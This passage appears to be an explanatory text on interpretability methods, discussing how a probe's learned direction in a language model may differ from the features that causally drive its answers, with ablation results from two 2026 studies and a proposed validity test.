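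The direction a probe learns may combine parts that affect the model's answer with parts that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines such a direction for truth judgements in Gemma-2-9B, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called *features*, from a list of 16,384. The paper ranks the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, and again by how strongly each affects the margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

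They then deleted small groups of features and counted how many of the model's answers changed:

| Deleted features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Deleting the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared features, but changed far fewer of the model's answers. So a probe can give considerable weight to features that have little effect on the model's answer.

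The size of the contrast may be overstated, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for the margin's sensitivity to them, which made a larger effect on the answers likely. The contrast was also smaller, at 12% against 9%, when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Among 800 statements, deleting shared features turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times. That looks more like a shift in the answer offset than a change in how the model tells true statements from false ones.

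Deleting a direction also tests something different from adding one. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) did both with a direction for good and bad outcomes in a model that chose actions after an announcement. Adding a realistic amount of the direction changed 3.8% of actions, compared with at most 1% for each of eight control directions. But deleting it only reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction could therefore influence the model's choices, but the model hardly depended on it when responding to a real announcement.

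The corresponding experiment for validity would delete the probe's direction at the layer where the probe works best, run the remaining layers, and recompute the AUC of the margin. If the AUC fell much further than it does after deleting a direction fitted to scrambled labels, the model would need the probe's direction to rank the arguments. If the offset moved but the AUC stayed the same, the direction would affect the model's lean towards one answer. An unchanged margin would suggest that the model relies on other information, or has a second copy of the same information that the probe did not need.
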